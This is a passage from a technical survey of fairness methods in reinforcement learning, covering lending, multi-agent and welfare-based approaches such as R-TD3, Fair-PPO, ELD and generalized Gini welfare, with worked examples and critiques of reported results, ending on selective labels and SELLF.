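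The first term compares immediate rewards. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions, calculated with $d$ itself, so it includes differences that appear only later. The best achievable returns from two states differ by at most $d$. For example, if two applicants with the same score always differ by 0.2 in expected reward and $\gamma=0.9$, the distance between them is $0.2/(1-0.9)=2$.

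The method learns adjusted rewards and dynamics that bring this distance between groups close to zero while keeping the problem similar to the original. Ordinary PPO can then train on the adjusted problem without a multiplier that might oscillate. But PPO then optimizes the adjusted reward instead of the bank's true profit, so the designer has to measure in the original problem how much the adjustment reduced profit.

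### R-TD3: fairness that counts more over time

In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023), the learner observes the state of the whole population at each step and sets a score threshold for each group, rather than deciding whether to approve one applicant. The population then responds, and the share of qualified people in each group changes.

Their method R-TD3 builds on TD3, which trains a policy with the help of two Q-networks and suits continuous actions such as thresholds. It minimizes

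$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(1-\frac{t}{H}\Big)L_t+\frac{t}{H}\,D_t\Big],$$

where $L_t$ is the loss from wrong decisions, $D_t$ is the disparity and $H$ is the number of steps. In an episode of 150 steps, disparity has a weight of 0.1 at step 15 and 0.9 at step 135. Yin and colleagues describe these weights as multipliers, but they follow a fixed timetable and do not respond to violations, so R-TD3 is closer to a fixed penalty.

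The timetable lets the learner accept some unfairness early on to reach a population in which fair decisions add little loss. This is the reverse of discounting, which gives early disparities the most weight. Loss has no weight at the last step, so if the measure is demographic parity, rejecting everyone at that step is as good as any other fair decision.

In the paper's simulation based on census data, R-TD3 made fewer serious errors over whole episodes than a group of baselines that chose the best thresholds for the current step and ignored their effect on the population. This gain came from planning ahead, which raised qualification rates in both groups. Adding the fairness term to TD3, as R-TD3 does, reduced accumulated disparity but increased accumulated loss.

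### Remembering who has already received something

The fairness of a decision often depends on who received what before, which the current state may not record. This was one of the problems with adding a penalty to PPO's reward, because the critic's input did not include the running disparity. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari et al., 2023) adds past allocations to the state.

Their example is a shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with some probability, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The objective is a form of Nash welfare, $\sum_i\log(U_i+1)$, where $U_i$ is the number of doughnuts customer $i$ has received. A customer's first doughnut adds 0.69 to this sum, and the tenth adds about 0.10.

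The server needs to remember all five totals, which have about 97 million possible combinations, far too many to try one by one. Alamdari and colleagues' method, FairQCM, therefore creates counterfactual experiences. After each serving, the program calculates how the same event would have changed welfare under other past totals and learns from those imagined cases too. This works because past doughnuts do not affect who comes to the counter. It would be harder in lending, where past loans change who applies and who can repay.

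They compared it with other kinds of memory, including a recurrent network that learns what to remember. The recurrent network learned faster to avoid wasting doughnuts, because it relied mainly on recent events.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes discounting past allocations to keep the memory small. If each past allocation loses 10% of its weight per step, a person who receives one unit at every step has a remembered total of at most 10, however long the process runs. An allocation from 20 steps ago counts for about 0.12. Discounting also changes the fairness requirement, because a group that the bank treated badly long ago loses its claim to compensation.

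### Optimism about profit, caution about fairness

A lender that learns from real customers can treat people unfairly while it is still learning. Satija and colleagues present an algorithm that provably avoids this in small problems. It needs one policy known to be fair by some margin, such as approving everyone, and then tries only policies that are almost certainly fair.

To decide which policies qualify, the program calculates a high and a low estimate of each group's return. It compares the high estimate for one group with the low estimate for the other, in both directions. Suppose a policy would give members of group 1 an estimated 4.0 loans each, with a margin of error of 0.3, and members of group 2 an estimated 3.6, with a margin of 0.5. The estimated gap is 0.4, but the largest plausible gap is $4.3-3.1=1.2$. This exceeds the tolerance of 1, so the bank may not use the policy yet.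 Four times as much data would halve both margins and reduce the largest plausible gap to 0.8, which is within the tolerance.

Using low estimates for both groups would not be safe, because it would give a gap of $3.7-3.1=0.6$ from the start, and the bank would adopt a policy whose true gap might be twice as large. Unlike group fairness, most safety constraints need only a single cautious estimate of the cost.

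Among the policies that pass, the bank chooses the one with the highest *optimistic* estimate of profit. This estimate includes a bonus for actions the bank has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring. The bank should not be equally optimistic about fairness, because it would then assume that untested policies were fair.

Satija and colleagues tested the algorithm on a lending problem with five decisions per applicant. Rejections could lower credit scores only in the disadvantaged group. The most profitable policy left a gap of 50 loans between the groups and gave the bank a return of 13.64. The best fair policy reduced the gap to 10 loans and the return to 13.58, a loss of 0.4%. That loss is close to the 0.3% that Wen and colleagues found for demographic parity in a similar simulation.

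During learning, the cautious algorithm almost never broke the limit. A baseline that treated its estimates as exact lost less profit but was often unfair. In RiverSwim, a standard test in which an agent swims along a row of states to reach a distant reward, the cautious algorithm broke the limit 3 times and the baseline about 2,500 times.

In the experiments, however, Satija and colleagues multiplied the margins from the proof by 0.0005 in lending and 0.0003 in RiverSwim, because with the full margins the algorithm would stay with its starting policy for far longer. The low number of violations is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover the algorithm with these smaller margins.

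The bound on lost return shows why the full version is impractical. One term covers the time the bank spends on the starting policy. In the version by Song and colleagues, who prove the same guarantee for several tasks at once, doubling the number of states multiplies this term by 8, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by 32. For tolerances below 1, halving the margin by which the starting policy meets the constraint multiplies it by 4. A bank with a few credit scores and short episodes might accept this, but the method also requires a finite set of states, which rules out most problems that need a neural network.

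### Guarantees for larger problems and for every step

L-UCBFair, the other method from Yin and colleagues, handles continuous states and actions by assuming that rewards, fairness scores and transition probabilities are all linear functions of $d$ features of the state and action. It can then estimate $d$ numbers per step of the episode instead of a value for every possible population. It divides the possible thresholds into regions, chooses a region with a probability that rises with its estimated value, and picks a threshold at random within that region.

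Unlike the algorithm of Satija and colleagues, L-UCBFair is optimistic about both reward and fairness. It therefore breaks the constraint while it learns, and its guarantee limits only the total. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, both the lost reward and the accumulated violation grow at most in proportion to

$$H^2\sqrt{d^3K},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The average per episode falls as $1/\sqrt K$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The guarantee also adds up signed violations, which means that a very fair episode can cancel an unfair one.

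These bounds become informative only after a very large number of episodes. The lost reward can never exceed $HK$, and the bound drops below this value only when $K$ exceeds $H^2d^3$. With 150 steps and ten features, that is 22.5 million episodes, even without the constants. In the experiments, loss and disparity both fell within 2,000 iterations, so the method did much better than its theory guarantees. But Yin and colleagues took the features from a neural network they had trained beforehand, which met the linear assumption only approximately. R-TD3, which has no guarantee, had a lower average loss than L-UCBFair when the goal was to equalize qualification rates.

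Deng and colleagues require fairness at every step of the episode. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from data, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and solves for the best policy under a slightly relaxed fairness limit. Again apart from logarithmic factors, the lost reward and the average violation in episode $k$ are each at most proportional to $k^{-1/3}$, so halving these bounds takes eight times as many episodes.

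The proof assumes that people in any state have at least some minimum probability of moving to any other state in a single step, so a borrower with the worst credit score would sometimes have the best one after a single loan. The bank must also approve every kind of applicant with some minimum probability, so that it keeps collecting data. With the rate used in the proof, this minimum is 50% in episode 8 and still 10% in episode 1,000, which could be very expensive if many applicants default.

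Deng and colleagues tested the method on a simulation based on American credit scores, with five score levels and eight steps per episode. They deliberately made the rewards unequal, so that at the same score, a repaid loan to one group earned a ninth of the reward of one to the other group, and a default brought nine times the penalty. At any given reward, their method was fairer than a fixed penalty on the squared gap, for both demographic parity and equal opportunity, and its results varied less between runs. This is some of the more direct evidence for constraints over fixed penalties, although it comes from a small problem whose rewards strongly favored discrimination.

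### Thousands of overlapping groups

A policy can treat men and women equally, and rich and poor equally, and still treat poor women badly. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing et al., 2025) addresses this problem. Ten yes-or-no attributes can define 1,024 groups, and comparing every pair of groups with Lagrangian PPO would take more than a million multipliers.

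Eaton and colleagues require a minimum reward for every group instead of equal rewards, which reduces the number of constraints to one per group. Requiring a minimum also removes any incentive to make a better-off group worse off to close a gap. However, it does not limit the difference between groups, so equal opportunity would need a different constraint.

FairFictRL, the simplest of the paper's algorithms, treats training as a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator looks at the average of all policies so far, finds the group whose reward falls furthest below the minimum and puts a fixed weight on that group's reward. If no group falls short, the weight is zero. The learner then finds the best policy for the average of the regulator's past weights, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The result is a mixture of all the policies from the game. The algorithm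 doesn't need a list of every constraint, as long as the regulator can efficiently find the worst-off group.

FairFictRL eventually converges to the right answer, but nobody has proved that it does so in a reasonable time, and convergence in similar games can take exponentially long in the worst case. Eaton and colleagues also give two algorithms with much better guarantees. One requires a small number of states, and the other requires groups with a special structure, such as those defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes. They used FairFictRL in their experiments because it is easier to program.

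Eaton and colleagues tested FairFictRL on a small network in which an agent moved between nodes. Each node belonged to one of three groups, which gave rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step. The highest-reward policy went to a node worth 0.3 and stayed there. The researchers then required an average reward of at least 0.04 per step from each group, which FairFictRL achieved after a few rounds.

Even this seemingly modest minimum lowers the average reward by at least a third. To collect 0.04 per step, the agent has to spend 40% of its time at nodes worth 0.1 and 20% at the one node worth 0.2. That leaves 40% for the best nodes, so the average reward can be at most $0.04+0.04+0.12=0.20$, compared with 0.30 without the constraint. The experiment used only three non-overlapping groups, so it did not test the case for which Eaton and colleagues designed the method.

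Another problem is that the mixture meets the constraints only on average, and each policy in it may treat some groups badly. If a lender drew one policy from the mixture and used it for a year, the applicants it turned away would not benefit from the mixture's average fairness. Eaton and colleagues propose counting only shortfalls, so that good results for a group under one policy can't offset bad results for that group under another.

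## Fairness among several agents or users

When a system serves several users or contains several agents, the designer has to balance a list of returns, $u=(u_1,\dots,u_n)$, with one entry for each user or agent. A traffic light controller, for example, serves drivers from four directions, and each direction builds up its own total waiting time. In a team of robots, each robot may learn its own policy and collect its own reward. These problems differ from that of a bank that accepts or rejects applicants, which can compare acceptance rates between two groups.

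Each agent's or user's return is an ordinary sum over time, so a critic can predict it, whereas it can't predict a true positive rate this way. But efficiency and fairness both depend on these returns. The total reward is their sum, and a method can make them more equal by raising the low ones, lowering the high ones, or lowering all of them. A smaller gap alone doesn't show which of these happened.

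### Fair-PPO: a penalty on past and predicted returns

Fair-PPO, the method that La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, compares agents that have a disadvantage, such as slow movement, with agents that don't. It can use any of three fairness measures:

- Demographic parity compares the two groups' average returns, which makes it a form of return parity.
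- Conditional statistical parity makes the same comparison within subgroups that share some legitimate attribute, such as a patient's medical priority.
- Counterfactual fairness compares each agent's return with its return in a copy of the world where every agent's disadvantage is switched on or off.

For demographic parity, the training objective is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[J^{\text{CLIP}}-c_1L^{\text{VF}}+c_2H-\lambda\Big(\alpha\,\big|\bar G_1-\bar G_0\big|+\beta\,\big|\bar V_1(s_t)-\bar V_0(s_t)\big|\Big)\Big].$$

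The first three terms are standard in PPO: the clipped objective, the critic's squared prediction error, and a bonus for varied actions. The $\alpha$ term penalizes the gap between the groups' average returns in the last episode, $\bar G_1$ and $\bar G_0$. The $\beta$ term penalizes the gap between the average returns that the critic predicts for them from the current state, $\bar V_1$ and $\bar V_0$. The designer fixes $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ before training, so $\lambda$ is a penalty weight, not a Lagrange multiplier. If the groups earned 40 and 30 in the last episode, the critic predicts 25 and 20, and $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$, then the penalty is $\lambda(0.5\times10+0.25\times5)=6.25\lambda$.

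The backward-looking term has a problem similar to that of A-PPO's threshold term. It is calculated from rewards the agents have already collected, so changing the network's weights doesn't change it, and its gradient is zero. The forward-looking term does have a gradient, but it acts on the critic. It pushes the two groups' predicted returns together whether or not their true expected returns have changed, and affects the policy only indirectly. Unless the code applies the penalties in some other way, $\alpha$ should make no difference, and differences between runs with different $\alpha$ would be due to chance.

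### Berry pickers: who loses the reward

In Allelopathic Harvest, some agents prefer red berries and others blue. They move around a grid, plant and ripen bushes of their own color, eat berries, and block their rivals. Half the agents on each side can move only every second turn, a disadvantage the penalty should offset.

La Malfa and colleagues tried 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The most detailed figures are in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gives the change in reward relative to ordinary PPO for the four policies with the lowest demographic disparity.

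| α, β | Disparity | Reward, slower agents | Reward, faster agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25 | 0.23 | −53% | −56% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.26 | −50% | −52% |
| 1, 1 | 0.29 | −47% | −47% |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.29 | −44% | −45% |

Disparity fell by up to 50–60%, but the slower agents, whom the penalty should help, lost about half of their reward too. La Malfa and colleagues present this as a comparable sacrifice by both groups, but most of the gain in fairness may simply reflect lower rewards for everyone. If the faster agents earned 100 under ordinary PPO and the slower ones 80, halving both would cut the gap from 20 to 10 without making either group better off. They also found no clear trend in $\alpha$ or $\beta$ separately, and disparity was lowest with $\alpha=0$, as one would expect if the backward-looking term has no effect.

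La Malfa and colleagues report, in graphs, that Fair-PPO did not make the overall distribution of rewards more unequal, as measured by the Gini index. The index is 0 when everyone has the same reward and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. It depends only on each agent's share of the total reward, so it stays the same when everyone's reward halves and can't show whether rewards fell overall.

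The 2026 version adds two older methods for comparison. FEN, which Jiechuan Jiang and Zongqing Lu introduced in 2019, has a controller that switches between selfish and fairer sub-policies. SOTO, by Matthieu Zimmer and colleagues, gives each agent one policy for its own reward and another for the team's. Fair-PPO and SOTO reached similar combinations of fairness and reward. FEN had the lowest disparity but by far the worst Gini index and average reward, because its agents ate berries until few were left. Agents using Fair-PPO's fairest policies spent much of their time ripening bushes, which helps others, while those using its least fair policies spent more time eating.

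### A hospital that treats fewer patients

In HospitalSim, three trained agents send patients to wards, assign escorts to patients who have trouble walking, and move doctors between wards. About 300 patients arrive per day. The rewards go to the patients rather than the agents, and the disparity is the difference in reward between patients with and without a physical impairment.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Disparity | Sent to the best ward |
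|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 | 6.0% |
| Fair-PPO (α = 0.25, β = 0.25) | 105.7 | 6.98 | 6.0% |
| Fair-PPO (α = 0.25, β = 0.5) | 105.8 | 6.62 | 6.0% |
| Fair-PPO (α = 0.5, β = 0.25) | 68.7 | 5.31 | 3.8% |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 | 19.7% |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 | 27.6% |

The fairest Fair-PPO policy cut disparity by 22% relative to PPO but treated 35% fewer patients. That leaves about 37 more people a day untreated, though La Malfa and colleagues don't report how many of them are impaired. SOTO treated three and a half times as many patients as this policy. A hospital that treats few people has less to distribute unequally, and dividing disparity by the number of patients treated roughly corrects for this. SOTO then has the lowest disparity at 0.038, followed by FEN at 0.053, PPO at 0.064 and the Fair-PPO policy at 0.077.

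Even the 35% may not be due to fairness. In a separate comparison that measured disparity within each level of medical priority, ordinary PPO treated only 63.9 patients per day, while the figures for FEN and SOTO hardly changed. PPO has no fairness term in either comparison, so its results must vary a lot for other reasons. In the separate comparison, Fair-PPO treated about as many patients as PPO, and its best setting cut the disparity among low-priority patients from 8.10 to 7.44 but barely changed the disparity at other priority levels.

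### Equity-Lagrangian Dual: a band around the average

A constraint can also apply to individual agents. Equity-Lagrangian Dual (ELD), which Nguyen, Pham and colleagues present in *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (2026), starts from a tolerance band around the average outcome $\bar x$. An agent's excess is the distance by which its outcome $x_i$ falls outside the band, on either side:

$$e_i=\max\big(0,\ |x_i-\bar x|-\tau\bar x\big).$$

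Suppose four agents complete 18, 10, 7 and 5 jobs. The average is 10, so with $\tau=0.2$ the band runs from 8 to 12 and the excesses are 6, 0, 1 and 3. ELD then measures how unevenly the agents share this excess:

$$\mathcal H=\frac12\sum_i|e_i-\bar e|.$$

Here $\bar e=2.5$, so $\mathcal H=\tfrac12(3.5+2.5+1.5+0.5)=4$, or 1 per agent. Nguyen and colleagues interpret $\mathcal H$ as the smallest amount that agents must transfer to one another to restore near-equality.

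That interpretation is wrong, because $\mathcal H$ is zero whenever all excesses are equal. If two agents complete 10 jobs each and two complete none, everyone is 5 away from the average and has an excess of 4, so the measured inequity is zero. With only two agents, $\mathcal H$ is always zero. It can also rise when a better-off agent gives something to a worse-off one. Outcomes of 9, 10, 1 and 0 are more equal than 10, 10, 0 and 0, but their $\mathcal H$ is 1 instead of 0. Limiting the total excess, $\sum_ie_i$, would avoid these problems, since it is zero only when everyone is inside the band.

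The rest of the method is close to Lagrangian PPO. Every $K$ episodes, the program applies the basic multiplier update to the inequity per agent, $\mathcal H/n$, with a limit that the designer sets. It subtracts $\lambda$ times an equity term from each agent's advantage. In versions where agents learn separately, this term is the agent's excess divided by the number of agents outside the band. In the example above, the term is $6/3=2$ for the agent with 18 jobs and 0 for the agent with 10.

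Nguyen and colleagues added ELD to several existing methods. In one task, four agents compete for a single server. The following table gives the share of time the server was in use, the shares of the worst-off and best-off agents, and $\mathcal H$. COMA and WQMIX are standard methods for training teams.

| Method | Server in use | Worst-off | Best-off | $\mathcal H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 16% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
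| COMA | 98% | 0.00 | 0.83 | 17.58 |
| COMA with ELD | 95% | 0.03 | 0.61 | 10.46 |
| FEN | 93% | 0.03 | 0.62 | 10.90 |
| FEN with ELD | 94% | 0.05 | 0.52 | 7.43 |
| SOTO (fairer version) | 98% | 0.00 | 0.93 | 21.19 |
| SOTO with ELD | 99% | 0.00 | 0.85 | 17.90 |
| WQMIX | 35% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| WQMIX with ELD | 78% | 0.03 | 0.51 | 9.08 |

ELD reduced inequity by 40% for COMA, 32% for FEN and 16% for SOTO, with almost no loss of server use. But the best-off agent under FEN with ELD still got about ten times as much as the worst-off, and under SOTO with ELD one agent still got practically nothing. Random actions score almost perfectly on equality because no agent gets much. With WQMIX, ELD more than doubled server use but halved the worst-off agent's share. Plain WQMIX must have missed better policies, as unconstrained PPO did in the lending tests.

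In the other task, ten agents chase moving resources, and those that collect more become bigger and faster. Graphs show lower inequity with similar or higher total reward. Nguyen and colleagues also varied a cap on $\lambda$ between 2 and 20. Inequity stayed high with low caps, and raising the cap above 12 to 15 made little further difference. Total reward hardly depended on the cap.

### The generalized Gini welfare function

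A welfare function combines all returns into one score that accounts for both their size and their distribution. The generalized Gini function, which John Weymark described in 1981, sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

$$\text{GGF}_w(u)=\sum_{i=1}^nw_iu_i^{\uparrow},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_n>0,\qquad \sum_iw_i=1.$$

With two users, a weight of 2/3 on the lower outcome and 1/3 on the higher gives outcomes of 6 and 5 a score of $\tfrac23\times5+\tfrac13\times6=5.33$. Outcomes of 10 and 2 score only $\tfrac23\times2+\tfrac13\times10=4.67$, although their sum is 12 instead of 11. The function approaches the plain average as the weights become equal, and the worst-off user's outcome as $w_1$ approaches 1.

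The function has three useful properties. Its score doesn't depend on which user gets which return. Moving one unit from the better-off to the worse-off user raises the score, for example from 4.67 to 5 when outcomes of 10 and 2 become 9 and 3. Raising any user's return also raises the score, so equalizing returns by only lowering the better-off user's reduces it, for example from 4.67 to 2 when outcomes of 10 and 2 become 2 and 2.

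The returns must be in comparable units. If a controller records one road's waiting time in seconds and another's in minutes, the function can rank the wrong road as worst-off.

When returns are random, expected welfare can differ from the welfare of expected returns. Suppose a policy tosses a coin at the start of each episode and gives one user 10 and the other nothing. Each user expects 5, so the welfare of the expected returns is 5. But the welfare of every episode is $\tfrac13\times10=3.33$, so the expected welfare is also 3.33. Expected welfare can never exceed the welfare of expected returns, because the generalized Gini function is concave. The welfare of expected returns suits users who go through many episodes, since their luck evens out, but expected welfare is the better guide if a user has only one episode.

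### PPO and DQN with welfare weights

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, brought the generalized Gini function (GGF) to deep reinforcement learning. In their algorithm, GGF-PPO, the critic predicts a separate return for each user, and users with lower predicted returns get larger weights when their advantages are combined. Suppose the predicted returns are 10 for user 1 and 2 for user 2, and an action has an advantage of −1 for user 1 and +0.8 for user 2. Ordinary PPO adds the advantages to get −0.2 and makes the action less probable. GGF-PPO calculates $\tfrac23\times0.8-\tfrac13\times1=+0.2$ and makes it more probable.

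GGF-DQN is a version of deep Q-learning in which the network predicts one value per user for every action, and the program picks the action with the highest welfare. Unlike GGF-PPO, GGF-DQN maximizes expected welfare, which is only a lower bound on the intended objective, and can't learn to choose actions at random.

Siddique and colleagues tested these methods on conserving two species (sea otters and the abalone they eat), a junction of four roads, and a data center with 16 computers. They did not test DQN on the data center. In all three settings, the welfare versions had higher welfare and a more even distribution than the originals. As expected, their average reward was lower, though the loss at the junction was limited. GGF-DQN did well on the two species, but GGF-PPO was best at the junction. Each weight was half the previous one, which favors the worst-served user mildly when there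 are two users and extremely when there are 16. In the data center, the worst-served computer had about half of the total weight and the best-served one had 1/65,535.

### Many weightings, and a memory of past rewards

Users of a system may not agree in advance on how to weight its objectives. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) trains one Q-network that takes the weights as an input, so that someone can choose them after training. One extension adds a memory of past rewards, and a second then adds random choice.

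Their example shows why memory of past rewards matters. Two users have received 10 and 0 so far, and welfare is a weighted sum of their rewards, with weights of 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the better-off. One action would give them 0 and 10 more, and the other would give them 5 each. If only future rewards count, the equal split has a welfare of 5 and the unequal action has a welfare of 2. The unequal action is better once past rewards are included, because it brings the totals to 10 and 10, for a welfare of 10, while the equal split brings them to 15 and 5, for a welfare of 7.

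The method looks for fair policies among those that maximize some weighted sum of the users' returns. This search is guaranteed to include a fair optimum only if policies may be random. Suppose three deterministic policies give two users returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third is the fairest, but every weighted sum ranks one of the other two above it. A coin toss between the first two gives (5, 5) on average, which is better for both users than (4, 4).

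In tests with five seeds on three simulations, including one with seven products to advertise, all three versions had higher welfare than standard multi-objective methods, and the full version, with memory and random choice, did best. Hypervolume, a common measure of quality, is the volume of outcomes that the learned set of policies can match or beat. The full version had a clear lead in hypervolume in collecting resources (24.4 against 17.5 for the best standard method) and a negligible one in advertising (10.62 against 10.55, with standard deviations of about 2). Siddique and colleagues note that the methods handle only discrete actions and fairness between individuals, not groups.

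### Correcting a policy after training

Retraining is expensive, and a company may learn only after deployment that its policy treats users unequally. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained policy $\pi$ unchanged and adjust its action probabilities as it runs:

$$\pi'(a|s,R)\ \propto\ \pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,R,a)/\beta\big).$$

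$R$ lists the reward each user has received so far in the episode, and a smaller $\beta$ gives a stronger correction. $Q$ comes from a separate critic, QFair, which is trained on recorded runs of the old policy with some random actions mixed in. The critic's reward at each step is the increase in welfare from that step's rewards $r$, $\text{GGF}(R+r)-\text{GGF}(R)$.

Suppose two users have 10 units and 2 units near the end of an episode, and the old policy gives the last unit to the richer user with probability 70% and to the poorer user with probability 30%. Welfare weights the poorer user's total by 2/3 and the richer user's by 1/3, so the unit adds 2/3 to welfare if it goes to the poorer user and 1/3 if it goes to the richer one. At $\beta=0.25$, the correction multiplies the odds of helping the poorer user by $e^{4/3}\approx3.8$, which raises the probability from 30% to 62%. The correction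 can't introduce actions that the old policy never takes, because their probability stays at zero.

Siddique and colleagues say their goal is to optimize the welfare of expected returns. But the increases in welfare over an episode add up to the welfare of its final totals, so QFair learns expected welfare, which differs from the welfare of expected returns, as in the coin toss.

The following results, from two simulations, compare ordinary PPO, the corrected version, and GGF-PPO trained from scratch. One simulation has four crops to harvest, and the other has three resources spread over four rooms.

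| Simulation | Method | Total reward | Worst-off crop or resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | PPO | 700.3 | 0.01 |
| Harvest | Corrected PPO | 804.1 | 0.03 |
| Harvest | GGF-PPO | 483.1 | 52.1 |
| Four rooms | PPO | 290.0 | 0.03 |
| Four rooms | Corrected PPO | 296.5 | 0.22 |
| Four rooms | GGF-PPO | 280.1 | 57.1 |

The correction raised total reward, so ordinary PPO had not maximized it, but the worst-off crop or resource still got almost nothing. GGF-PPO helped the worst-off far more, but reduced total reward by 31% in the harvest task and only 3% in the four rooms. Training on welfare can also fail, as with A2C, another policy-gradient method, which left the worst-off crop at zero even with welfare weights. The correction did better with the two species, where the corrected policies had the highest minimum populations of all methods.

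### Choosing a limit, a penalty weight or welfare weights

As with two groups of applicants, the designer has to choose a tolerance for a constraint or a weight for a fixed penalty. With a welfare function, the designer has to decide how much more a gain matters when it goes to someone worse off. For example, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 make a gain to the worse-off person count twice as much.

For two users, the generalized Gini function is itself a penalty on the gap:

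$$\text{GGF}_w(u)=\frac{u_1+u_2}{2}-\frac{w_1-w_2}{2}\,|u_1-u_2|.$$

With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the penalty is a sixth of the gap. It is always less than half the gap because $w_1-w_2$ is less than 1. A penalty of more than half the gap can make it worthwhile to reduce the better-off user's return even when nobody else gains.

The approaches differ most when no policy is fair enough. Suppose the tolerance is a gap of 0.5 and only three policies are possible.

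| Policy | Returns | Sum | Gap | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 2 | 12 | 8 | 4.67 |
| B | 7 and 4 | 11 | 3 | 5.00 |
| C | 2 and 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.33 |

No policy meets the constraint, so a Lagrange multiplier keeps rising. Once it passes 4, the program selects C, which is worse than B for both users. Capping the multiplier at 2 would keep the program at B, but the method would then amount to a fixed penalty of 2. A fixed penalty of 1 also selects B, and one of 5 selects C. The welfare function can't select C whatever its weights, because both users are better off under B. It selects B here but doesn't indicate that the remaining gap is six times the tolerance.

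## Equal opportunity when outcomes are seen only for accepted people

A real bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, unlike the banks in the simulations so far. Such outcomes are called selective labels, a term that Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, credit to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Courts have the same problem, because a judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended. The problem affects equal opportunity, whose denominator includes rejected people who would have repaid, but not demographic parity, because a bank can count acceptances without knowing who would repay.

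### Why the gap among accepted applicants is always zero

Suppose a bank calculates true positive rates from the only outcomes it has, those of accepted applicants.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 8 | 4 |
| Would repay and accepted | 6 | 1 |
| True positive rate | 6/8 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Rate among accepted applicants | 6/6 = 100% | 1/1 = 100% |

The true gap is 50 percentage points, but the bank measures zero. It would measure zero under any policy that accepts at least one good borrower from each group. The bank sees outcomes only for people it accepted, so the acceptance rate it measures among good borrowers is 100% in both groups.

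The equal-opportunity gap is always zero when it is measured only on accepted people, so a fairness method that trains on it has no effect. A Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero stays there, A-PPO's penalties are never applied, and the factor $2\alpha(q_1-q_2)$ in ELBERT-PO is zero for any weight $\alpha$. Tuning doesn't help either, because every setting looks equally fair and the designer picks the most profitable one.

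A bank could instead test a new policy on people whom an earlier policy accepted. The measured gap is no longer zero by definition, but it can be wrong. If the old policy accepted group 2 members only if they scored 7 or more, a new cutoff of 6 accepts every group 2 borrower in the old data, and the bank has no data on good group 2 borrowers with scores of 5. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) proves that the gap carries over to the whole population if past acceptance depended only on group membership. Banks also select on credit scores, so they can't rely on this result. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in criminal justice, where the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

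### Why a strict cutoff does not correct itself

Collecting more data will not fix the problem if the lender keeps rejecting the same people. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new lender that needed 70% of its loans to be repaid. The lender first accepted people above a cutoff on a credit score that ranges from 300 to 820, then fitted a model to their outcomes and used it for later decisions. When the starting cutoff was 650 or more, those decisions were essentially useless however much data the lender collected, while some lenient cutoffs led to nearly optimal decisions.

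Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that a learner that changes its rule only after visible mistakes cannot recover from a cutoff that is too strict, because nobody sees that a rejected applicant would have repaid. They propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance and weighting each observed outcome by the inverse of that chance. If the bank accepts a certain kind of applicant 10% of the time, each accepted one counts as ten.

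The number of extra mistakes such exploration causes depends on how precisely the bank needs to know the gap. In *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2019), the bank begins by accepting everyone, which is fair because both groups' rates are 100%. It then uses the outcomes to choose among rules that appear fair. Over $T$ applicants, the number of extra mistakes grows as $T^{2\alpha}$, while the possible excess over the fairness limit shrinks as $T^{-\alpha}$, for a chosen $\alpha$ between 1/4 and 1/2. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 applicants the bank could choose about 100 extra mistakes and an excess of 10 percentage points, or about 400 extra mistakes and 5 points. Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. They assume that the population never changes, so the result leaves out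 the effect of loans on borrowers.

### How SELLF fills in the missing outcomes

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, by Giovani Valdrighi, Isabel Valera and Marcos Medeiros Raimundo, introduces SELLF ("selective labels in long-term fairness"), a version of PPO for populations that change. SELLF trains a second model, the label predictor, to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying. It uses the real outcomes for accepted applicants and draws outcomes for rejected ones from the predicted probabilities. It then calculates the disparity across all applicants, treating the drawn outcomes as real.

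The calculated disparity is accurate only if the predictions are. Suppose 50 applicants in group 1 would repay, the bank accepts 40 of them, and the predictor correctly counts the other 10. In group 2, 40 applicants would repay and the bank accepts 20 of them, but the predictor counts only 5 of the other 20. The calculated acceptance rate among applicants who would repay is then 80% in both groups, although the true rate in group 2 is 50%.

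| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 40/50 = 80% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Calculated rate | 40/50 = 80% | 20/25 = 80% |

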